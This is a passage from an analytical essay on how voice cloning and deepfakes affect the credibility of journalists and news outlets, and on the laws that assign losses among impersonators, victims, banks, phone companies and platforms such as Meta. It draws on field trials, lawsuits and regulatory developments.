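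A second trial with the same newspaper used video instead of pictures. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments in advance, describes a plan to divide about 150,000 subscribers into three equal groups in late September 2025. An earlier version of the entry gave the figure as 100,000. One group received an email with an article and a quiz on spotting deepfake videos, another received an email with a different article, and the third received no email. The groups were about 16 times as large as those behind the subscription result, so the trial should measure any effect about four times as precisely. However, any effect will look smaller because the trial will count everyone in the first group, including those who never opened the email. The registry lists the trial as completed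 but gives no results, and the slides from July 2026 cover only the first experiment.

### When readers suspect the newspaper's own pictures

Suspicion about an outlet's own work seems to hurt the outlet. In the University of Warwick working paper *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article about protests in California from The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. Some saw it with the original news agency photograph and others with an AI-generated picture of the same scene. Half of each group also saw a line naming the picture's source. Everyone could then ask for the website's weekly newsletter, and afterwards they said whether they thought the picture was AI-generated.

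| Picture shown with the article | Thought AI had made it | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI picture, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI picture, labelled as AI | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Adena and colleagues report that the type of picture made no detectable difference to newsletter requests overall. But among people who misjudged where the picture came from, requests were about 10 percentage points higher with an AI picture, and among people who judged correctly, they were lower by about as much.

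People who thought they had seen an AI picture asked for the newsletter less often, whatever they had actually seen. This explains both halves of the result, because people who misjudged a real photograph thought it was fake, and people who misjudged an AI picture thought it was real. The result therefore need not mean that AI pictures are more attractive when they go unnoticed.

The researchers did not randomly assign people's beliefs about whether the picture was AI-generated, and they asked about the picture only after people had decided about the newsletter. Readers who disliked the article may therefore have been quicker to call its picture a fake. The label gives a better test because the researchers assigned it at random and it made people more likely to recognise the AI picture. In the analysis based on the label, believing that a picture was AI-generated lowered people's ratings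 of the website, but the effect on newsletter requests could not be distinguished from chance. One participant thought the label meant that AI had written the whole article.

The table's most worrying figure for journalists is the 47 per cent who thought a genuine news photograph was AI-generated. A credit naming the photographer and her agency lowered that figure by only four points, which could be chance. Listeners may come to doubt genuine broadcasts in the same way, and presenters would then lose credibility because of fakes they had nothing to do with.

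### Reporters and presenters whom impersonators have copied

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation, found at least 100 journalists in 27 countries who had been targeted by deepfakes between December 2023 and December 2025. Most commonly, scammers used a well-known face to win people's trust, according to RSF's *Dealing with Deepfakes* (2026). Television presenters are especially exposed because audiences recognise and trust them and there are many hours of footage to copy, according to the Coalition For Women In Journalism's *Distorted Reality*. Time on air therefore builds a presenter's credibility while also giving forgers more material.

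Other impersonators want to spread a political message. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that at least two fake videos on X appeared to show its press freedom reporter, Cristina Caicedo Smit, delivering the news. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking group, described a video of Thibaut Bruttin, the head of RSF, that began with genuine footage of him presenting the organisation's annual report and then switched to a synthetic copy of his voice talking about victims of the "Zelenskyy regime". Viewers could have caught the fake by checking RSF's channels, where it never appeared.

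Some of these fakes are meant to damage the journalist's credibility rather than borrow it. Free Press Unlimited's *AI-Driven violence threatens journalists' safety and press freedom* analysed 58 incidents, five of which involved sexual images of journalists. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Target Journalists, Especially Women, Worldwide* (2026) summarises RSF's cases, 74 per cent of which targeted women, and lists defamation, harassment and physical threats among the consequences.

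Such attacks can also drive people out of the profession. A report for UN Women surveyed women who included journalists, activists and human rights defenders, and 6 per cent said that someone had targeted them with deepfakes, according to Radio Generation's *UN Women report warns of rising AI driven online abuse* (2026). The same research links online violence in general to self-censorship and withdrawal from work, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO report warns AI-driven abuse threatens women journalists globally* (2026). A reporter who stops appearing on camera to avoid being copied loses the exposure that builds a reputation.

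There is much less evidence about money. RSF counted only cases that somebody noticed and documented, so its count shows that copying happens but not how often. Nobody has compared copied journalists' earnings with those of similar colleagues. RSF mainly describes the time that journalists spend documenting and reporting hundreds of fakes, and the harm this does to their mental health. It wants employers to take on part of the work. Employers that do so bear some of the burden created by their presenters' fame.

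Impersonators copy news outlets too. Free Press Unlimited describes Doppelganger, a Russian-funded operation that imitates the websites of news organisations. A newspaper that wants to benefit from scarcity has to keep such copies away from its readers, and checking its own articles more carefully won't do that.

### What is a voice worth without its owner's name?

A presenter's voice can also bring in money when nobody claims that the presenter is speaking. Narrators and actors have always sold their voices, and some broadcasters now license synthetic versions. In 2024 the American network NBC used a clone of the sports commentator Al Michaels's voice, with his agreement, to narrate personalised summaries of the Olympic Games. Michaels could not have read millions of different summaries himself, so cloning created a new use for his voice.

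A lawsuit by David Greene, a former National Public Radio host, concerns the value of a voice heard without its owner's name. Google's NotebookLM turns a user's documents into a podcast with synthetic hosts, and several people thought the male host sounded like Greene. In autumn 2024 a former colleague emailed to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google, according to Neowin's *NPR host David Greene sues Google over NotebookLM voice*. Greene sued in a Californian court in January 2026, accusing the company of "deliberate acts of theft" in his complaint, *Greene v. Google* (2026). Google says the voice is based on a professional actor it paid, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*.

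Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that Greene was really complaining about its copying of his recordings and that copyright law therefore overrode his claims. Judge Charles Breyer disagreed and returned the case to state court in July (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion to Remand*, 2026). He reasoned that Greene objected to NotebookLM producing a voice like his, and that nobody can hold copyright in a voice. He found the claims just like Bette Midler's, "but with AI rather than a voice actor".

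In October a California judge rejected Google's demurrer, an early attempt to end the suit by arguing that the complaint would fail even if everything in it were true (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether Google copied Greene's voice.

The evidence that Greene's recordings trained the voice is weak so far. According to Particle.news, the suit cites a forensic analysis that was 53 to 60 per cent confident that they did. If those figures are probabilities, they are little better than a coin toss. An actor with the relaxed manner of American public radio might sound like Greene by accident. But Greene argues that the method doesn't matter, because Google deliberately made the host sound so much like him that ordinary listeners mistook it for him.

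NotebookLM's host doesn't claim to be Greene, unlike the voicemail in Steve Moser's voice. Users who don't recognise Greene get a pleasant, fluent voice that a good actor could also provide. Users who do recognise him may believe, as his former colleague did, that he chose to lend it. If his account is right, he has lost a licence fee, some control over what his name seems to endorse, and the chance to offer another buyer exclusive use of his voice. In Kuch and colleagues' experiments, a familiar voice carried over hardly any of its owner's reputation, which suggests that the fee is a larger part of the loss than the trust.

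Recordings of less famous speakers may also be useful to AI companies as raw material, because Lavan and colleagues' listeners judged clones of real people to be human far more often than synthetic voices that copied nobody. Book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta, alleging that the companies used their voices to develop AI systems, and both companies have asked judges to dismiss the suits (MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026)). An unknown narrator is in a weaker position than Greene in one respect, since no friends will write to say they recognised the voice.

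A journalist who never advertises anything can tell her audience that every advert in her voice is fake, much as the Pinellas sheriff's office tells residents that it will never phone them for money. Once she licenses a clone of her voice to one advertiser, she can no longer say this, and listeners have to check each advert. The fee has to compensate her for the credibility she loses among people who don't check. An actor has less to lose, because audiences expect actors to read other people's words.

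### Genuine recordings that politicians call fake

Voice cloning can also hurt reporters whose voices nobody has copied, because it makes it easier for the people they investigate to deny a genuine recording. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend". In 2017, before voice cloning was cheap, the American mayor Jim Fouts dismissed recordings of himself making offensive remarks as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine.

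*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether such denials work. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of real scandals involving politicians, about 11,800 from a written report and about 3,500 from a video. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. Some of these statements suggested that nobody can tell what is true any more, while others blamed the politician's opponents and urged supporters to rally round.

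Both kinds of denial increased support for the politician when used against written reports, among supporters and opponents alike. They worked better than apologising or saying nothing, and at least as well as a plain denial. They mostly failed against video, though in one experiment the appeal to supporters helped a politician caught on camera, while the appeal to uncertainty did not. Schiff and colleagues had expected denials to lower trust in the media, but generally found that they didn't. In a further experiment, they found that fact-checking removed the politician's gain.

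A lie could discredit a reporter's written account but usually not a video, which gives an idea of how much a recording helped a reporter. That advantage depended on viewers thinking that video was hard to fake. The paper appeared in February 2024, only weeks after the fake Biden call, so its participants had probably come across few convincing fakes. People who have heard a good clone may treat recordings more like the participants treated written reports. The experiments did not test sound on its own, which is easier to copy than video.

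Reporters also have to deal with true denials. On 4 December 2026 the office of Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, announced that a clip in her voice was an AI fake, Newsroom America reported. Reporters can't tell whether such a clip is real by listening to it, so they have to find out where it came from. Repeating a true denial without checking it makes later false denials more believable.

### The outlet, the star and the unknown reporter

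Cloning doesn't hurt all reporters equally, because listeners weigh a reporter's record along with her recordings. Suppose a listener starts at even odds on whether an official took a bribe, and a reporter then publishes a genuine recording. Before cloning, the recording multiplied the odds by 100. Now it multiplies them by only 1.25, as in the earlier example of a phone call. Suppose also that a well-known reporter is 50 times as likely to publish such a story if it is true as if it is false, while listeners assume a factor of only two for an unknown reporter. If impersonators often copy the well-known reporter, so that listeners can't be sure the story is hers, her factor might fall from 50 to five.

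| Who publishes the recording | Listener's confidence before cloning | Listener's confidence now |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known reporter | 99.98% | 98% |
| Well-known reporter whom impersonators often copy | 99.8% | 86% |
| Unknown reporter | 99.5% | 71% |

When recordings were hard to fake, an unknown reporter with a tape was almost as convincing as a famous one. Now a reporter's reputation matters far more, and the unknown reporter hasn't built one yet. This is the clearest case for saying that cloning raises the value of an established reputation, though the figures are invented. The gain is also only relative, because the famous reporter is no more believable than before and has to do more checking to remain as believable.

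Outlets are best placed to gain, as long as they control how readers reach them. The Süddeutsche's readers came through its own website and emails, where a fake reporter would struggle to appear. An outlet also has many reporters, so a fake of one of them damages only part of what it sells, and it can add provenance records to everything it publishes. Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers* describes the audience's demand for evidence and sources as an opportunity for news publishers. Readers who once checked a story against a recording may be willing to let a newsroom do the checking.

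A star is more exposed, because her value is concentrated in one face and voice. In the model of noisy sources, fakes in her name add noise that no editor can filter out. If they raise her noise from 1 to 5 while the rest of the internet also reaches 5, her audience has no reason to prefer what it sees under her name, and the share of its reliance that it places on her falls from three-quarters to a half. She can avoid this by moving her audience to a channel she controls. The economist Paul Krugman left the New York Times in December 2024 and now writes on Substack, a newsletter service that takes a tenth of subscription income and lets writers keep their mailing lists. A subscriber who gets a letter from the same address every week has more reason to believe it than a stranger has to believe a clip.

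Cloning is probably a minor reason for such moves, since writers were leaving for newsletters years before it became cheap. They want independence and a larger share of the income. A newsletter does let the writer gain more from scarce trust, because most of the reader's payment goes to her instead of an employer. But she also has to find and report the fakes herself, without the help that RSF wants employers to provide. A writer with a large paying audience can hire someone to do this, but a moderately successful one may be safer on a newspaper's staff.

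Cloned voices matter less to an unknown reporter than the general rise in doubt. Nobody gains much by copying her, but the Institute for Security Studies' *AI and Africa's 'counterfeit' journalists* describes AI-generated presenters who now pose as investigative reporters in several African countries, and audiences can't easily tell her from them. That confusion makes it more expensive to build a record. In the restaurant guide example, readers pay newcomers only what a worthless guide costs to make, so an honest new critic now loses $100,000 on the first guide instead of $40,000. Later premiums repay the loss in theory, but few people starting out can afford to wait for them.

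An established outlet can spare her most of that loss by publishing her work under its own name. But it takes a risk, as Franklin did with his recommendations. An editor who knows that every mistake will make readers more suspicious of the whole outlet may prefer to hire someone who already has a record.

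## Who pays when a voice is used without permission?

When a scammer clones an officer's voice, the fraud usually harms the resident who sends money and the officer whose genuine calls go unanswered. Laws can shift some of those losses to the impersonator, or to a company that could have stopped the fraud, which affects how much credibility an impersonator can borrow.

In the worked game, an attempt costs an impersonator $90 and a believed fake brings in $900, so impersonators break even when one listener in ten acts. Suppose the authorities catch one attempt in 100 and fine the impersonator $9,000. An attempt then costs $180 on average, so impersonators break even only when two listeners in ten act, and listeners can act on twice as many genuine messages without attracting more fakes. To make impersonation unprofitable even when everyone falls for it, the fine would have to exceed $81,000.

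### The impersonator

In 2024 the FTC finalised a rule against impersonating government agencies and businesses. The rule lets the agency ask federal courts for civil penalties and for money to repay victims. It covers the voicemail in Steve Moser's voice because the caller posed as an officer of a sheriff's office. It doesn't cover the call in the voice of Deborah Del Mastro's daughter, though faking a kidnapping for ransom is a crime under other laws.

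In a 2024 notice, *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, the FTC proposed extending its ban on impersonating government and businesses to cover individuals. The commission held an informal hearing on the proposal in January 2025, according to *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments* by the consumer group TINA.org. The FTC's 2026 account of the rule still mentions only government and businesses.

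The FTC has brought a dozen cases under the rule and obtained over $70 million for consumers, about 2 per cent of what Americans reported losing to impostors in 2025 alone. Most of the defendants are companies, some accused of posing as the government to sell health insurance or debt relief. Regulators can find such companies much more easily than an anonymous caller.

An impersonator may not pay even when everyone knows who he is. Steven Kramer was fined $6 million for the fake Biden calls, while Paul Carpenter earned $150 for making the recording. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in June 2025, and he told the Associated Press that he would not pay the fine.

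### The person copied

In Bette Midler's case, Judge Noonan valued her voice at what the market would have paid for it. Moser would get almost nothing by that measure, because nobody was going to hire him to read advertisements. His loss is that residents trust his calls less, and a licence fee doesn't measure that.

Voices in the United States are protected mainly by state law, which David Greene is relying on in his case against Google. The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and appearance, and would make people and companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorized ones, according to Donaldson (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026 and sent it to the full Senate. María Elvira Salazar and Madeleine Dean introduced the House version (Office of Congresswoman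 María Elvira Salazar, 2026).

On the committee, Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised concerns about free speech, and Alex Padilla pointed to the burden on platforms (Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*). Penalties could reach $750,000, according to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*. Critics including the American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, warn of a "heckler's veto", in which anyone who dislikes a video can get it taken down by complaining.

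Earlier versions of the bill exempted news reporting, criticism, satire and parody. An exemption protects the person who made the video if the case reaches court. But a platform that earns a few cents from a clip has little reason to risk a large penalty while it decides whether the clip is satire. News organisations also worry that an official in Junichi Fukuda's position could report a genuine recording as an unauthorized clone, and that a nervous platform might remove it.

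Denmark has proposed a similar right with a milder penalty. On 8 October 2026 the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill against sharing realistic digital imitations of people without their consent, which she hoped would take effect at the New Year (B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026)). Two earlier target dates, in March and July 2026, had passed. Under the draft that the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described, protection lasts for 50 years after a person's death, and the person copied can use the removal procedures of the EU's Digital Services Act. Under the government's 2025 plan, people who share a fake would not face fines or prison but might owe compensation, according to The Star's *Denmark seeks to make it illegal to spread deepfake images* (2025). Regulators can fine a platform that ignores a report.

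Stampe told the Danish news agency Ritzau that a video had made a photograph of her appear to speak. She said it may have been labelled as satire, but at worst people could still mistake it for her. She would let the courts separate satire from abuse, but admitted this would be hard. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the bill withdraws protection for satire and political criticism when the content is misinformation that seriously endangers others. This makes the courts' task harder. The think tank Justitia objected to an earlier draft because Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation". A parliamentary question to the minister in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* raised that objection, and also whether deepfakes had ever actually threatened Danish democracy.

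Cyprus enacted a comparable right in March 2026, with much less attention, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*. Both countries put the right in copyright law. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) criticises the Danish version for turning a personal right, which nobody can sell, into a kind of intellectual property. A performer short of money might then permanently sign away the rights to their voice. The American bill limits that danger by capping licences at ten years.

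None of these rights would have helped Moser much. He could not ask a platform to remove a voicemail, and a right to compensation is of little use against someone he can't find.

### The person deceived and the bank

American banks generally have to refund electronic transfers that a customer did not authorize, but the customer usually bears the loss if a scammer persuades her to make the transfer herself.

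Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms in Britain have had to refund people whom a fraudster tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 a claim and normally within five working days. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, but neither exception applies to vulnerable customers. The rules cover only bank transfers within the United Kingdom, so a British parent who wired a ransom to Mexico, as Del Mastro did, would get nothing under them. Neither would someone who bought cryptocurrency and then sent it to a scammer from their own wallet.

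The usual objection to refunds is that they make people careless. The game gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Without refunds, listeners stop acting on every message once 10 per cent are fake. If the bank refunds all but $100 of the $900 loss, a listener loses only as much from a fake as she gains from a genuine message, so acting on every message makes sense until half of them are fake. Everybody would then be willing to pay impersonators, and banks would have to block nine in ten fraudulent payments to make impersonation unprofitable.

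Real victims lose more than the £100, because they also go through days of fear and embarrassment without being sure the bank will accept their claim. Few parents who hear what sounds like their daughter screaming think about refund rules. Carelessness is a more serious worry with investments, where the customer has weeks to decide and a refund would cover the loss on a gamble.

The cleverest part of the British scheme is that the receiving bank pays half. The fraudster, or someone lending him an account, is that bank's customer, so the bank can check who opened the account and notice that money arrives from strangers and leaves within minutes. The victim's bank sees only a customer who insists on making a payment.

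### The phone company and the maker of the clone

The FCC ruled in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers who use one therefore need the recipient's prior consent, except in an emergency. Recipients can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. Since a June 2025 Supreme Court decision, judges in these suits no longer have to follow the FCC's interpretation, so a court could decide that the law doesn't cover cloned voices.

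The ruling covers the use of artificial voices in calls, not the theft of an identity. A company that licenses an actor's voice for its automated calls still needs consent from the people it calls, while a human mimic who dials by hand is not covered by the ban. The scammer is still the main defendant, but phone companies pay when they break their own duties, as when Lingo Telecom paid a $1 million penalty over the Biden calls.

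The FTC's 2024 notice proposed holding the supplier of a cloning tool liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that customers would use the tool for unlawful impersonation. A 2024 Tennessee law covers tools whose main purpose is to copy people without permission. Neither test would easily cover a general service that most customers use honestly. Strict liability for every misuse would push providers to verify consent, but scammers could still download a free model, so honest customers would bear most of the burden.

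The EU has relied on labels. Under its AI Act, providers of generative systems must mark synthetic sound, images and video so that software can recognise them, and anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally must disclose it. Obviously satirical or artistic works need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, with a narrow exception for the labelling of older generative systems, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes.

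A duty to disclose and mark fakes places little burden on impersonators, because scammers won't disclose them and marks are easy to lose or avoid. The duty may help indirectly if platforms that sell adverts check them for marks before showing them.

### What platforms earn from scam adverts

Platforms can make money from a stolen likeness. The media research firm Fenimore Harper found that advertisers had paid Meta more than £21,000 in a month to run over 250 adverts for an investment scam that used deepfakes of the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, according to the consumer group Which? (2025).

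Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on 6 November 2025 that Meta had internally projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. The figure also covers illegal gambling and banned medical products, so it is not an estimate of income from impersonation. Horwitz's article is among the prize-winning work in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

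According to Meta's documents, the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam adverts that carried "higher legal risk", such as those falsely claiming to represent a public figure or a brand. It expected penalties of up to $1 billion. According to one document, this income almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators.

Meta banned an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more in its advertising auctions, a practice it called "penalty bids". In the earlier example of a fake endorsement, $1,000 of adverts found ten victims. A price 50 per cent higher would raise the scammer's cost from $100 to $150 a victim, which hardly matters to someone taking $900 from each, and the platform would collect the difference. Higher prices should still drive out the least profitable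 scams. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests after the change found fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take steps costing more than 0.15 per cent of revenue. That was about $135 million over half a year, or about 4 per cent of the $3.5 billion. Stone said the 0.15 per cent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

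He called the 10 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but declined to give a corrected one. He also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58 per cent over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. User reports are an imperfect measure because people may be discouraged from reporting when their reports are ignored. Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of valid reports about scam messages.

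The most informative evidence concerns China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that about 19 per cent of Meta's advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut this to 9 per cent in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 per cent. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Meta had halved the share within months, so it was able to prevent much of this advertising.

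American platforms have mostly avoided paying victims because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects web companies from liability for what others post. Courts have begun to question whether this protection covers adverts a platform helped to make. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors said they clicked on adverts that appeared to show the television investor Kevin O'Leary and a Bank of America executive, Savita Subramanian. Scammers had allegedly made the adverts with Meta's AI tools. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, a ruling that the law professor Rebecca Tushnet thought should concern many company boards (Tushnet (2026), in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*).

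Victims have had less success since. Another judge dismissed a similar suit because the investors had not alleged that Meta helped to create the adverts (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*). In June a California judge threw out a proposed class action over Meta's AI tools and investment scams because federal securities law barred the state claims (Law360, *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*). A judge has allowed a different claim, that Meta broke its own promises to users about scam adverts (MediaPost, *Judge Largely Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scam Ads*). In October 2026 Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over such adverts (Washenko, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads*).

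### Who can prevent the fraud most cheaply?

The trade newspaper American Banker describes the dispute over Meta as a fight over whether the platform, the bank or the victim absorbs the loss. In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued more generally that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to avoid it.

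English judges used similar reasoning two centuries earlier. In *Price v Neal* (1762), a man who had paid bills bearing a forged signature sued to recover his money from the innocent person who had presented them. Lord Mansfield refused because the payer was responsible for knowing the signature of the person who had supposedly drawn the bills. The rule made sense while handwriting was hard to copy and the payer had examples to compare. Nobody has that advantage with a cloned voice, so the easiest precaution is something other than recognizing the voice.

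The platform is usually best placed to check an endorsement in an advert. If checking an advertiser's identity costs $200 and 100,000 people see the advert, the check costs a fifth of a cent per viewer. No viewer could investigate the endorsement for that. The platform also sees the advertiser's payment details, earlier complaints and other adverts, while each viewer sees one video.

Making the platform pay for every loss, however, could lead it to reject too many honest campaigns. If each of the ten victims in the fake endorsement example loses $900, a platform that had to refund them would pay out $9,000 on a fraudulent campaign. Since it earns $1,000 on any campaign, fraudulent or not, it would turn away every advertiser with more than an 11 per cent chance of being a fraud. But if an honest campaign is worth $4,000 in total to the advertiser, its customers and the platform, the rule that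 does the most good overall is to refuse only advertisers with more than about a 31 per cent chance.

| Rule for turning advertisers away | Refuse if the chance of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|
| Meta's threshold for a ban, according to its documents | 95% |
| Platform refunds every victim in full | 11% |
| Honest advertisers and victims both count | 31% |

The figures other than Meta's are invented, but they show why both sides can be right. A platform that bears none of the loss lets through many probable frauds, and one that bears all of it turns away many honest people. NetChoice fears a similar effect on speech. Making a platform pay only after it has ignored a warning can reduce the second problem. EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a similar rule in November 2025, under which a platform that fails to remove fraudulent content it knows about would have to repay banks that have refunded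 the victims.

Phone scams are different because no platform sells the message and each call reaches one person. Calling back costs the listener about $9 in the game, which is a small amount if she already has doubts. But she would have to spend that on nearly every call that matters, and a caller posing as a kidnapper will do all he can to stop her. The bank only has to check payments, which are far fewer than calls, and it can delay a large transfer to an unfamiliar account. In most of these cases, it is therefore better for the bank to bear the loss than the customer, though she should probably still bear some of it if she ignored a specific warning from the bank.

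In October 2024 hackers took over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to recommend a cryptocurrency scheme to her friends. One of them, Mike Lavery, lost C$40,000 because he thought he was talking to "a trusted friend who has a really good reputation", he told Reuters. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports about the account, but it stayed online for weeks and at least four other military colleagues lost money. Because the scammers were using her real account instead of a cloned voice, Meta could have stopped the fraud by reviewing that account after the first few reports.

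Rules on likenesses and refunds are national, but impersonators can work from anywhere. The Danish Ministry of Culture acknowledges that a fake removed in Denmark may remain visible to users in other countries. In the recruiter's case, an Edmonton police investigator traced C$65,000 of the stolen money to bank accounts in Nigeria, which were out of his reach. Canadian courts can, however, reach banks and platforms that do business in Canada.
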